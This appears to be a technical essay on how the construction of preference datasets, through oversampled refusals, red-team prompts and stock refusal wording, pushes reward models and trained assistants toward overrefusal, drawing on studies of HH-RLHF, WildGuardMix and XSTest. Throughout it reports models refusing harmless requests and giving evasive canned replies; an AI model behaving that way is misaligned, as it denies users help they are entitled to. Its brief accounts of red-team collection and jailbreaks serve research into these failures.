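For a single prompt, we can treat all refusals as one answer and all compliant replies as another. If refusals make up 60% of the chosen answers and 5% of the rejected ones, the refusal's score is ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.48, and the compliant reply's is ln(0.40/0.95), or −0.87, a gap of 3.35. Counting mixed pairs gives the same gap, because the refusal is chosen over the compliant reply in 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of all pairs, the reverse happens in 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%, and ln(57/2) is 3.35.

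A gap of 3.35 means a 96.6% chance that the refusal is preferred, but no one has judged whether refusing this prompt is right. The people who built the pairs determined the gap by their choice of the two sources. It would have been 2.10 if refusals had made up 30% of the chosen answers, and zero if refusals had been equally common in both sources.

In one common method, the developer draws N answers from a model and a judge picks the best as the chosen answer. The way the pairs are built still affects the size of the score gap. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse a version in which the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the same model. The score of an answer y is then the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. The ratio is the probability that y is the best of N divided by the probability of drawing y once. They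 prove that these scores rank the answers as the judge does.

The differences between the scores depend on N, though. Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt 10% of the time and the judge ranks every refusal above every compliant answer. Treating each type as one answer again, the formula gives a gap of 0.75 for N = 2, 1.55 for N = 4 and 2.48 for N = 8, even though the judge's ranking is the same each time. Raising N cannot reverse a preference, as the one-in-eight rule can, but it can change how much higher the reward model scores refusals. This matters when a policy is trained on the score with a KL penalty.

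Developers usually take the rejected answer from the same N candidates. If the judge is consistent, the better of any two answers wins every time they are compared. As with a sample that contains only cases, no finite scores fit the data best, so the learned scores depend on the limits placed on the reward model. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned score gaps approach those of the fresh-draw version as N grows.

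### When no set of scores fits

So far the selected data have fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because a bonus for one class of answers is a difference of scores. Other selection rules don't have this property. For example, suppose annotators like a full refusal, a partial refusal and a compliant answer equally, so that each wins half its comparisons. If the team keeps every pair that the more cautious answer won and one in eight of the others, the log-odds become 2.08 for full over partial refusals, 2.08 for partial refusals over compliance, and 2.08 for full refusals over compliance. No scores can produce all three values, because the first two differences in score must add up to the third.

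Pukdee and colleagues describe what the reward model learns in such a case. They show that the loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

the average over compared pairs of KL(ω(y beats y′ | x), σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

The KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted win probability is from the one in the data, and each pair of answers is weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model whose preferences are closest to the data's, and which model is closest depends on the mix of comparisons.

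In the example with partial refusals, the true gap between a full refusal and compliance is zero, but the learned gap is about 3.07 if the kept data contain the three types of pair in equal numbers. It approaches 2.08 if nearly all the pairs compare full refusals with compliance, and 4.16 if almost none do. The size of the error therefore depends on pairs that the team may have included for unrelated reasons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a related theorem that the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution of answers if no Bradley–Terry model captures the preferences exactly.

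More data does not remove this kind of error. In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on two sets of preferences. Both sets had the same best-fitting scores, but a Bradley–Terry model could reproduce only one of them. With 131,072 examples, the networks came close to the best-fitting scores on both sets. Their predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the set that a Bradley–Terry model could reproduce and 6.6 points on the other.

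They also warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for pairs in which someone made the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are then far from independent. Developers create such pairs when they repair a flagged failure and pair the repaired version with the original.

Selection by outcome also changes the share of comparisons that comes from each kind of prompt. In the one-in-eight example, harmless prompts supplied half the mixed pairs before selection and a quarter afterwards. A reward model that has to compromise between the two kinds of prompt will therefore put less weight on the harmless ones. This effect is in addition to the shift in their labels.

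The number of mixed pairs also matters. Pukdee and colleagues define the connectivity of a dataset, which measures how well its comparisons determine the score differences that matter in later use. Two reward models that differ only in a constant bonus for refusals give the same score difference for any pair in which both responses are refusals or neither is, so only mixed pairs can distinguish them. If mixed pairs are scarce, connectivity is low, and a few selected pairs determine the whole bonus.

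One experiment measured connectivity on real data by training reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and testing them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, reached accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. The model trained on SHP, which has much higher connectivity to the test pairs, reached 78.4%, and the one trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82.2%. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of selection by outcome.

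### Experiments on the ratio itself

A laboratory could test this derivation cheaply by taking a large set of labelled mixed pairs, making versions that keep all, a half, a quarter or an eighth of the compliance wins, and training a reward model on each. Each halving should raise the average score of refusals relative to compliant answers by ln 2, or about 0.69. No published experiment appears to have tested this for refusals. The nearest evidence concerns flattery, length and formatting.

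Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs in a preference dataset. The sentence went into the chosen answer with probability 30%, 50% or 70%, and otherwise into the rejected one. They changed the text instead of discarding pairs, but the resulting win shares are the same as if they had added the sentence at random and then selected pairs by outcome. A probability of 70% corresponds to s1/s0 = 7/3 and a bonus of 0.85 for the sentence, and 30% to a penalty of the same size.

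They then tested standard Bradley–Terry reward models on clean pairs and on pairs with the flattering sentence in the rejected answer. The table gives the accuracies when 80% of the training pairs contained the sentence.

| Probability that the chosen answer had the sentence | Implied b | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy with the sentence in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 82.3% | 90.7% |
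| 50% | 0 | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 86.4% | 79.7% |

The last column falls as b rises, as the derivation predicts. Accuracy on clean pairs does not fall, also as predicted, because b cancels when neither answer contains the sentence. The derivation does not explain why clean accuracy was four points lower at 30%. It implies that b depends on the win share, not on how many pairs contain the sentence. The drops in the last column were 8, 6 and 11 points when 20%, 40% and 80% of the pairs contained it, so the effect was already substantial at the lowest level. Li and colleagues report accuracies, not score gaps, so their results confirm the direction of the shift but not its size. An earlier paper, *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), used the same sentence with only an 80/20 split, so it cannot show how the effect varies with the ratio.

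Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, discarded pairs by outcome to stop reward models from favouring long answers. They removed pairs won by the longer answer until, for each difference in length, longer and shorter answers won equally often. Judging by the win shares they report, this meant discarding about a fifth of the longer answers' wins in WebGPT, a third in Stack and two fifths in RLCD.

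The correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.72 to −0.13 in WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 in Stack. In RLCD, where the selection was heaviest, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, possibly because RLCD's chosen and rejected answers come from different prompts, one of which asks for unhelpful output. The reward model can then learn anything that distinguishes the two sources, including features that tend to accompany length. Accuracy also fell by 7 to 9 points in the three datasets, though part of that drop may be due to the smaller training sets. The experiment shows that discarding pairs by outcome can strongly change which answers a reward model scores highly, but it covers only one degree of selection per dataset.

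Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every pair containing lists from a dataset, then added varying small numbers of pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. Before the addition, the reward model preferred the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the dataset (at most about 100 pairs), and to 79.5% at 1.4%. For bold text, the preference rose from 57.5% to 88% with 0.7% added. Because the formatted answer won every added pair, s0 was zero and b was infinite however many pairs were added. The increase therefore shows how fast a model moves towards an unlimited preference in one pass through the data, but is only weak evidence about the effect of a moderate ratio.

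Developers could at least count how often answers with a given feature win in their own data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for several stylistic features in 2,500 training pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train several open reward models. When only one of the two answers was full of jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. The same count for refusals would give their sample share, but calculating b also requires their population share.

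The closest experiment on refusals trained policies without a reward model. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, used 10,000 pairs on harmful prompts, all won by refusals, and 10,000 on benign prompts. In one version the benign pairs compared two helpful answers, and in the other a helpful answer beat a refusal. The versions therefore differ in which responses are compared on benign prompts, while refusals win 100% of the harmful pairs in both. Results also varied widely between runs. With the first version, a Llama model refused 29.5% of benign prompts in one run and 74.8% in another that nominally differed only in the order of the training data. An experiment on the ratio would need several runs at each setting to separate its effect from variation of this size.

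## Oversampled refusals and refusal wording as a sign of safety

The derivation of the bonus b assumes that refusals form one class that the reward model can identify perfectly. A real reward model has only the text, so it must identify refusals by features such as an apology, a statement of inability or a warning about the law. If almost every answer with these features is labelled good in the training data, the model may learn to give a high score to any answer that has them, whatever else it contains.

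### Refusals in public training data

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets and sorted them by reason. In a "should not" refusal, the model declines because the answer would be illegal, dangerous, explicit or an invasion of privacy. In a "cannot" refusal, it lacks the ability or the information. For example, a text-only model cannot draw a picture, and no model can fix code that the user forgot to paste in.

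More than half of the refusals (4,894) came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations with chatbots. OpenOrca supplied 1,315, Natural Instructions 1,182, ShareGPT 884, Alpaca 120 and Dolly 27. These are chat logs and instruction datasets, not preference pairs, so the counts cannot show how often a refusal was preferred to another answer. They also cannot show how common refusals are, because von Recum and colleagues started with known refusals and searched for similar text.

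The two kinds of refusal are hard to tell apart by their wording. Many models decline in one short sentence without giving a reason, so the annotators had to infer it from the prompt. When four people independently labelled 501 of the refusals, all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Agreement on ordinary refusals is probably higher, since the researchers picked these 501 for their variety.

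A reward model may have the same difficulty. If it learns from harmful prompts that a short statement of inability is a good answer, it could also give a high score to a response that wrongly says the assistant can't read a table. "Cannot" refusals also go out of date. Pairs that rightly favoured declining to describe a photograph favour the wrong response once the assistant can process images.

Some developers select in the opposite direction. According to von Recum and colleagues, the makers of some public fine-tuning datasets leave out refusals on purpose because they want models that do not refuse.

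Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) also found a mixed picture when they audited actual preference pairs, from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Crowdworkers had tried to get harmful answers from a model and marked the more harmful of two answers, which made the other one the chosen answer. The researchers read about 4,200 conversations that ended in a chosen answer. In 11.8% the model refused or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5% it failed to perform, for instance by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. In the remaining 43.7% the answer was harmful and was chosen only because the alternative was worse.

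So refusals were a small minority of the winners in this dataset, but they could still have received a high score. Their score depends on how much more common they were among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, which the audit did not cover. Suppose we count the whole 11.8% as refusals and treat the two answers in each pair as independent draws. The formula for pairs built from two sources then puts refusals 1.88 above other answers if they made up 2% of the rejected answers, but only 0.19 above if they made up 10%.

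### Two training sets for safety classifiers

The clearest counts come from the training data of safety classifiers, separate models that check whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. The table covers only answers to harmful prompts.

| Answer and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
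|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix have the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals, or 0.58%, have the label "harmful".

These counts mean that a classifier could do well on harmful prompts without judging harm at all. A rule that calls every refusal unharmful and every compliant answer harmful would be right on 89% of the WildGuardMix answers and 93% of the GR-Train answers. In GR-Train, the log-odds of the "unharmful" label are about 7.1 higher for refusals than for compliant answers. In WildGuardMix, no finite value of this difference fits best, just as no finite intercept fits best in a sample that contains only cases.

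This pattern can arise without anyone discarding examples. Feng and colleagues explain that developers often generate the unharmful answers with safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful answers with models that lack such training. Preference pairs can acquire the same kind of imbalance when their chosen and rejected answers come from different sources.

Feng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the two sets treated refusal language as evidence of harmlessness, even in answers that were harmful overall. Two classifiers trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it did this far less. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe answers, which contain direct refusals as well as offers of other help, explanations of the possible harm and attempts to move the conversation to a safer topic.

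This difference is consistent with varied safe answers weakening the association, but does not prove that they do. The classifiers also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training data, and the study did not train the same classifier with and without the 5,200 answers. Size also seems to matter, since the smaller classifier in a family was generally more affected than the larger one.

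We cannot use these classifiers' error rates to predict how far a reward model would overrate refusals, because a classifier labels one answer at a time, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons, including many in which helpful content wins. The same gap in the data would still affect a reward model, however. If refusals win every pair on harmful prompts, refusal wording never appears in a losing answer there, so the reward model gets no training signal to separate the wording from the decision to withhold something harmful. Adding pairs in which refusals lose would provide that signal.

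### Judges that compare two answers

Language models that judge pairs of answers are a closer match because they also make comparisons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 such judges, all released in 2023 or 2024. In one test, the two answers differed only in apologetic wording, so the correct verdict was a tie. Nine judges preferred the apologetic version, whose wins exceeded its losses by 39 to 97 percentage points. One judge was almost neutral, and another preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

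The effect was much smaller when the two answers came from different models and so differed in content. In that case, adding the apology to one model's answers changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points.

A fixed bonus in a Bradley–Terry model would have a similar effect. A bonus of 1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73% when two answers are otherwise tied, but only from 5% to 13% when the answer with the bonus is much worse. If reward models treat apologies as these judges do, the wording will matter most where annotators were nearly undecided. We cannot trace the judges' preference to their training data, though, because most of their developers have not published those data.

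Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also point out a problem with checking judges against human labels. If 80% of the safe answers in a human-labelled dataset contain an apology, a judge can agree with the humans by detecting apologies. In their results, the judges that agreed with people more often were not consistently the ones that ignored such wording. Held-out accuracy can hide a learned preference for refusal wording, just as it hides the shift b.

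### How reward models and users rank refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had both people and reward models evaluate different styles of refusal. They wrote ambiguous queries, such as "What methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions?", and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. In this example, the user was either a company's IT specialist or someone planning to break into corporate networks.

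GPT-4o wrote five answers to each query. One complied fully, one only declined (direct refusal), one declined and gave a reason (explained refusal), and one declined but offered related information (redirection). The fifth, which the researchers call partial compliance, gave general information but left out anything the user could act on, without saying so.

In the user study, 480 participants in the United States adopted assigned motives and each rated eight answers on seven-point scales, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The first row of the table shows the baseline rating for full compliance, and the other rows show each style's difference from that baseline.

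| Answer | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

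Participants liked direct refusals least on every scale, and partial compliance reduced their satisfaction less than half as much. But their ratings are a poor guide to safety. The style of the answer explained 21.9% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found it, while the user's motive explained only 0.04%. Participants reacted well to full compliance even when playing someone with bad intentions.

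Zheng and colleagues then scored all five styles with five open reward models and a GPT-4o judge. They used their own 45 queries and 440 from CASE-Bench, a set of queries that look harmful but can be harmless in context. Each query appeared three times, once alone, once with a benign motive and once with a malicious one.

The motive affected the reward models' preferences far more than the users' preferences. On the 45 harmless-looking queries, most models favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was benign, and direct or explained refusals when it was malicious. On CASE-Bench the models' rankings differed, and two of the five ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. Zheng and colleagues also report that the models often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four styles that withhold something, although users liked it best of the four.

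These results count against the simplest version of the worry, that a reward model scores refusal wording highly on every prompt. If it did, refusals would also have ranked first on prompts with benign motives. The results don't rule out a smaller bonus for refusal wording, which can raise the scores of refusals without changing the order of the answers.

The low rank of partial compliance has two possible explanations. It is the only one of the four styles without a refusal statement, so a bonus for refusal wording would lower its rank. It is also deliberately vague, and annotators might reasonably prefer a full answer to a harmless request and a clear refusal of a harmful one. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed answers with the same content, with and without the refusal statement.

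### Refusal statements and reasons

Kim and Kim made that kind of separation in training data by dividing each safety answer into a refusal statement, which declines the request, and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with it. They fine-tuned models on the statement alone, the rationale alone or both. All versions used the same 256 harmful requests, so the share of safety examples stayed the same.

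They tested the models on the safe prompts from XSTest and on OKTest, another set of harmless prompts with risky-looking words. A judge model counted an answer as compliant only if it did what the user asked, so partial refusals and evasive answers counted as false refusals. The last column shows compliance with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct.

| Model | Safety answers in training | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OKTest | Harmful compliance |
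|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 52% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale only | 29% | 40% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 61% | 59% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement only | 44% | 47% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Rationale only | 25% | 23% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 51% | 45% | 0% |

Removing the statement from the full answers cut false refusals by between a third and a half. Moving it from the beginning of the answer to the end lowered Llama's false refusals on XSTest from 61% to 40%. Rationales that named the requested act led to 20% false refusals, compared with 34% for those that used only a phrase like "such a request".

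Two further versions suggest that repeating the same wording matters at least as much as the meaning of the refusal statement. In one, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, and Llama's false refusals on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, nearly as high as with the refusal statement. In the other, they used 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of a fixed one, and the rate was 45%, lower than with the fixed thank-you.

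A likely explanation is that the opening became a marker of the safety examples. The training data contained only one kind of continuation for answers that began with it. A reward model could also learn such markers, because they distinguish the refusing batch from the rest of the data. A developer who searched only for apologies and statements of inability would miss them.

The association can also be tied to particular words in a request. In five more versions, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only when the request contained one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot", which affected about 51 of the 256 answers. Compliance with harmless requests containing the chosen word was 6 to 17 percentage points lower than in the other four versions. Each figure is based on only 50 test prompts, so the smallest difference is about three answers.

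The effect also appeared without fine-tuning. When Kim and Kim put two safety examples into the prompt of the untuned Llama model, it falsely refused 48% of the XSTest prompts if the examples contained both parts and 19% if they contained only the rationale. Two examples can hardly have taught the model what a refusal is, so the wording must have drawn on associations from its earlier training.

These experiments show that the form of safety answers affects overrefusal even when their share of the training data stays fixed. However, the models were fine-tuned only to imitate answers, without comparisons in which one answer was preferred to another.

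### When refusing is the right answer

A refusal is often the better answer to a harmful request, so a reward model that favours refusals there may have learned what its annotators wanted. The same objection applies to the classifiers, because an answer that only declines contains nothing harmful, and the labels in WildGuardMix may all be correct. A random sample of real answers to harmful prompts would probably also contain very few harmful refusals.

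If so, correcting for the sampling rates would not remove the association, because the data contain almost no answers that combine refusal wording with harmful content, and a classifier cannot learn from them which of the two to follow. Feng and colleagues made classifiers rely less on refusal wording by switching off a small set of internal components. This reduced the errors caused by that reliance by about 79% on one test set, and the classifiers still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

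Kim and Kim also show that models can learn to refuse most harmful requests without training on the usual refusal statement. When the statement was left out of the safety data, compliance with the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. On four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, average compliance with and without the statement differed by no more than one percentage point. The statement may therefore add a little safety on direct requests, but most of the protection came from training on the reasons.

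Clear refusal wording also lets users know that the model has declined. Partial compliance conceals this by design, yet participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues rated it as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, because they could not see what the answer had left out. Giving some reward to an open refusal may therefore be right even where users would prefer the vaguer answer.

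High scores for refusals on red-team prompts are therefore not evidence of a fault in the reward model. A developer could look for one by scoring responses to harmful requests and to similarly worded harmless ones. If refusals also outscore good answers to the harmless requests, the reward model overrates refusals. To test whether the wording is responsible, the developer could compare two refusals that give the same reasons, one with a standard opening and one without it. The difference would show how much the opening adds to the score, and the developer could then decide whether telling the user clearly that the request is refused justifies that increase.

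## Oversampled red-team prompts and the cues they teach

Refusal wording is a cue in the answer, but prompts contain cues too, and adding red-team prompts changes what those cues predict. In theory this need not do any harm, because selecting prompts doesn't change the chance that a refusal wins on any given prompt. A reward model that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones therefore learns the same preferences however many red-team prompts the developer adds.

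A real reward model has to infer harm from the text, and a few words are often not enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* points out that a question about killing a Python process contains the phrase "how to kill a python".

### When the reward model recognises only a word

The following is a derivation, not a measured result. Take all the prompts in ordinary use that contain a certain alarming word, and suppose that 2% of them are harmful. Refusals win 90% of the mixed pairs on the harmful prompts and 20% on the rest. A reward model that responds only to the word has to use one score gap for all of these prompts. The best gap matches the pooled share of refusal wins, which is

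0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.4%.

The log-odds are −1.30, so the helpful answer scores higher. Now the team adds red-team prompts that contain the word until half the prompts with the word are harmful. The pooled share becomes

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%.

The log-odds are now 0.20, so the refusal scores higher on every prompt with the word, including the harmless ones, on which annotators still prefer the helpful answer four times out of five. This happens even though the team has discarded no data.

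The preference reverses once harmful prompts make up three sevenths (43%) of the prompts with the word. If the team starts with 1,000 such pairs, 20 of them on harmful prompts, adding 715 red-team pairs reaches that point. Those 715 would be less than 1% of a dataset of 100,000 pairs. A small overall share of red-team prompts can therefore still cause the reversal, because the effect depends on their share among prompts with the same cue.

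Most reward models probably do better than this without being perfect. Suppose a reward model can also detect a cue that correctly identifies 95% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones. It then learns one score gap for prompts that look harmful and another for prompts that look harmless. The table shows how often refusals win in each group. Where the figure is above 50%, the model gives the refusal the higher score.

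| What the reward model can distinguish | Group of prompts | 2% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word | All | 21% | 55% |
| The word and a 95% accurate sign of harm | Looks harmful | 40% | 87% |
| The word and a 95% accurate sign of harm | Looks harmless | 20% | 24% |
| Actual harm | Harmful | 90% | 90% |
| Actual harm | Harmless | 20% | 20% |

With the ordinary mix, the imperfect reward model favours helping on every prompt, including the harmful ones, which is why teams add red-team prompts. With the half-and-half mix, it favours refusing on 95% of the harmful prompts, but also on 5% of the harmless ones. The model that detects only the word favours refusing on all of them. A reward model that better distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts can avoid these mistaken refusals. Outcome-dependent selection is worse in this respect because it changes the win shares on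 each prompt, so even a model that distinguished the prompts perfectly would learn the bonus b.

### Mixing two kinds of preference pairs

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) combines ordinary prompts with red-team prompts, both written by crowdworkers (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). For the helpfulness part, workers asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two answers at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. For the red-team part, they picked the more harmful answer, and the other was labeled "chosen" in the dataset. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a similar interface, in which the instructions were to "make the AI behave badly".

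Anthropic largely left workers to decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Roughly 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues also dropped every pair for which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. This rule depends on the label, so it is a mild form of outcome-dependent selection. But it removes weak preferences in both directions, so it would tend to widen score gaps without favouring refusals in particular.

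Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 pairs, ranging from all helpfulness pairs to all red-team pairs in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of pair did far worse than chance on the other. A likely reason is that the answer that does more of what the user asks tends to win on ordinary prompts, while the answer that does less tends to win on red-team prompts. A reward model trained on only one kind of pair would learn one of these preferences and apply it to both kinds of prompt.

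When the training data contained both parts, larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept all the data but multiplied the loss on red-team pairs by up to 10. A weight of 10 has the same effect on the best-fitting scores as including each pair 10 times. Judging by the sizes of the two parts, it raised the effective share of red-team pairs from about 31% to 82%. Accuracy on helpfulness pairs fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which the derivation requires.

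These experiments are valuable because they used actual reward models and changed only the mix. But they do not isolate the effect of the prompts, because the two parts also differ in what the workers had to choose. Overall accuracy can also hide a large change in mixed pairs.

### What the red-team part contains

In their audit of this dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues compared the vocabulary and topics of the two parts. The helpfulness part makes up about 73% of the data and contains many conversations about cooking, history and holidays. Its typical words include "oregano" and "squash". The red-team part has far more slurs and crime-related words, and its topics include digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. A reward model could therefore often classify prompts by part from their vocabulary and topic, without detecting whether the request was harmful.

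Some of the red-team prompts were harmless. One worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and another asked whether time flows only forward. Workers still had to choose the more harmful answer to these prompts, so a refusal would probably have been labeled the better answer. In the helpfulness part, a refusal to answer the same question would have been labeled the worse one.

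The audit also counted 50 identity terms, words that refer to groups of people. "Old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the red-team part. In the derivation's terms, each identity term is a word whose red-team share differs from its share in ordinary use. A reward model that processes prompts poorly could learn that refusing is the better answer to a question that mentions Muslims, even when annotators would prefer a helpful one.

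In the audit's sample, 43.7% of the chosen "harmless" answers were harmful, and some workers had little choice. In one example, a self-described detective wanted to frame someone for murder. The chosen "harmless" answer asked whether he had any homeless friends he could choose instead, and the rejected one suggested accusing the victim of an earlier killing as well.

One person labelled each conversation, so Chehbouni and colleagues had 400 conversations labelled again to check for disagreement. The overall percentages barely changed, but agreement on individual conversations was only moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50). The percentages are therefore more reliable than any single label.

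The answers that failed to perform make up 44.5% of the sample and, together with the refusals and explanations (11.8%), outnumber the harmful ones. In many of these pairs, the training signal may have favored any failure to engage over an answer that engages, which is a broader lesson than "refuse harmful requests".

### Training with and without the identity terms

To find out what models learn from these pairs, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of the data. The first contained only the helpfulness part, the second was the full dataset, and the third left out every pair whose prompt contained one of the 50 identity terms. This filter cut the training set by about 4%, from 160,800 to 154,076 pairs. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers and then applied direct preference optimization.

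They tested the models on the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, with 25 answers to each prompt. The table gives the share of answers they counted as refusals.

| Model | Training data | Refusals, safe prompts | Refusals, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
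| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

Adding the red-team data sharply raised refusals on both kinds of prompt. This comparison does not isolate the effect of prompt selection, because the added pairs also came with different instructions and kinds of answers.

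Comparing the full and filtered versions better isolates the effect of prompt selection, because the workers and instructions are the same and the filter depends only on the prompt. Filtering lowered refusals of safe prompts by about 11 points in GPT-2 and 5 points in OPT, but raised them by about 1 point in Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell in all three models. In GPT-2, the log-odds of refusing fell by about 0.5 on both safe and unsafe prompts, so on this test filtering made refusals rarer in general without making the model better at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones.

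In a second test, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts about discrimination from XSTest, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". These differences roughly matched how the terms were distributed across the two parts of the dataset. Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

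This is the best available evidence that an uneven spread of prompts can turn a harmless word into a cue for refusal, but it has limits. Chehbouni and colleagues deliberately chose small, old models because these had not had extensive safety training. Small models should be the most vulnerable, according to the derivation above and Bai and colleagues' results on model size. The filter also removed the terms from both parts of the data, whereas a sharper test would have kept them and equalised their shares.

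The measure of refusal is also a problem, because Chehbouni and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a claim not to understand could count as a refusal. When they asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data apologised and said it did not understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of answers from GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on only the helpfulness part. Some of the measured overrefusal therefore probably comes from imitating the many failed answers among the chosen ones.

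The experiment used no separate reward model, so it cannot show what scores such a model would have learned to give. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examines reward models and reports that they systematically devalue references to minority groups. However, that finding concerns words in the answer, and the paper does not trace the low scores to a surplus of red-team prompts.

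### What the annotators had to choose

The derivation assumes that annotators answer the same question about every prompt, but Anthropic's workers did not, and Bai and colleagues think this contributed to overrefusal. Earlier in their project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues reason that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good score on red-team prompts, and was easier to learn than being helpful.

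Workers were told to pick the more harmful answer, and each conversation continued from the answer they picked, so later turns followed harmful replies. The model could learn from the data what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to someone with bad intentions. Bai and colleagues call the missing skill "hostage negotiation", in which the assistant explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps talks the user out of it. They recommend that other developers let workers pick the better answer.

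Anthropic's next project shows how much the instructions to workers matter. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), the earlier models often gave canned, evasive replies to sensitive questions. In later tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a more nuanced and transparent answer to an evasive one if both were about equally harmless. The earlier kind of model's harmlessness ratings fell as training went on, and Anthropic suspected this was because the model became more evasive on red-team prompts. Workers judged answers to red-team prompts in both projects, but the new instructions penalised evasive answers, which the old ones had rewarded.

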